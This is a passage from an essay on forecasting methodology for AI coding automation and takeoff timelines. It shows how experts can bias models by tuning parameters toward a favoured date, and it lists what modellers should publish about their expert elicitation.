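The danger is that she will adjust her parameters until the model gives the date she already favoured. The AI Futures Project's very simple forecast, in which the speedup of coding takes about 21 months to reach the 20 needed for full automation, shows how easy this is. Suppose an expert thinks three years is more plausible. Any one of these changes would give her that date:

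| Change | Date of full automation | Speedup of coding after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the doubling time from 5 months to 8.5 | 36 months | 3.7 |
| Lower the present speedup from 2 to 1.13 | 36 months | 1.7 |
| Raise the speedup needed from 20 to 148 | 36 months | 6.3 |

An expert's preferred date gives her no reason to change one parameter rather than another, yet the possible changes imply very different things about the next year. If she changes the number she is least sure of until the model produces her date, the result is just her own forecast, but a reader may take it as independent support. People who choose parameter values for their own models are especially prone to this, because they see the date every time they run the model.

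Before showing the expert the model's date, the modeller can ask for her own forecast of the date and show her nearer results, such as next year's speedup or the effect of doubling her team. She may know something about those results that doesn't come from her view of the date. If she then wants to change a parameter, she should give a reason that would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the date, such as "My team tried this last year and gained much less" rather than "2028 feels too early." If her forecast still differs from the model's, the modeller should publish both, as Lifland does with his own forecast and his model's.

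The modeller shouldn't press experts to agree. Cooke and Goossens argue that the aim is to describe the experts' uncertainty accurately, and that trying to reduce it is a mistake.

### What to publish

Experts may not want their names next to their numbers, particularly if they work for a company with a stake in the answer. Cooke and Goossens list the experts' names and affiliations but publish each person's estimates and reasoning separately, under labels such as "expert 1". Only qualified reviewers can see who gave which answer. Readers might still guess who said what if the panel is four people from well-known laboratories, so the modeller should agree on the arrangement with the experts before they answer.

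Readers also benefit from being able to enter their own parameter values, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets them do for Davidson's model. It also shows the results of 10,000 sampled sets of values and an analysis of which parameters matter most.

For a model that relies on expert judgment, a modeller should publish:

- the exact wording of every question, with any examples, data or background that the experts saw
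- how many people the modeller invited, how many answered, how the modeller chose them, and whose answers the modeller removed and why
- each expert's quantiles and reasons, both before and after any discussion or feedback
- the results of any calibration questions
- the formulas that turn answers into parameters, the starting distributions and the code
- how closely the fitted distributions match the experts' answers, including the worst misses
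- which parameters the model treats as related, and the evidence for each relationship
- the model's output for each expert separately, then the combined output and the weights behind it
- the combined output with equal weights, and with each expert left out in turn (in one nuclear panel, performance weighting had given a single expert all the weight, and leaving that expert out cut the calibration score from 0.52 to 0.05)
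- each expert's direct forecast of the outcome, recorded before the expert saw the model's
- every parameter value that came from the modeller and not from an expert or a measurement, with the effect of changing it
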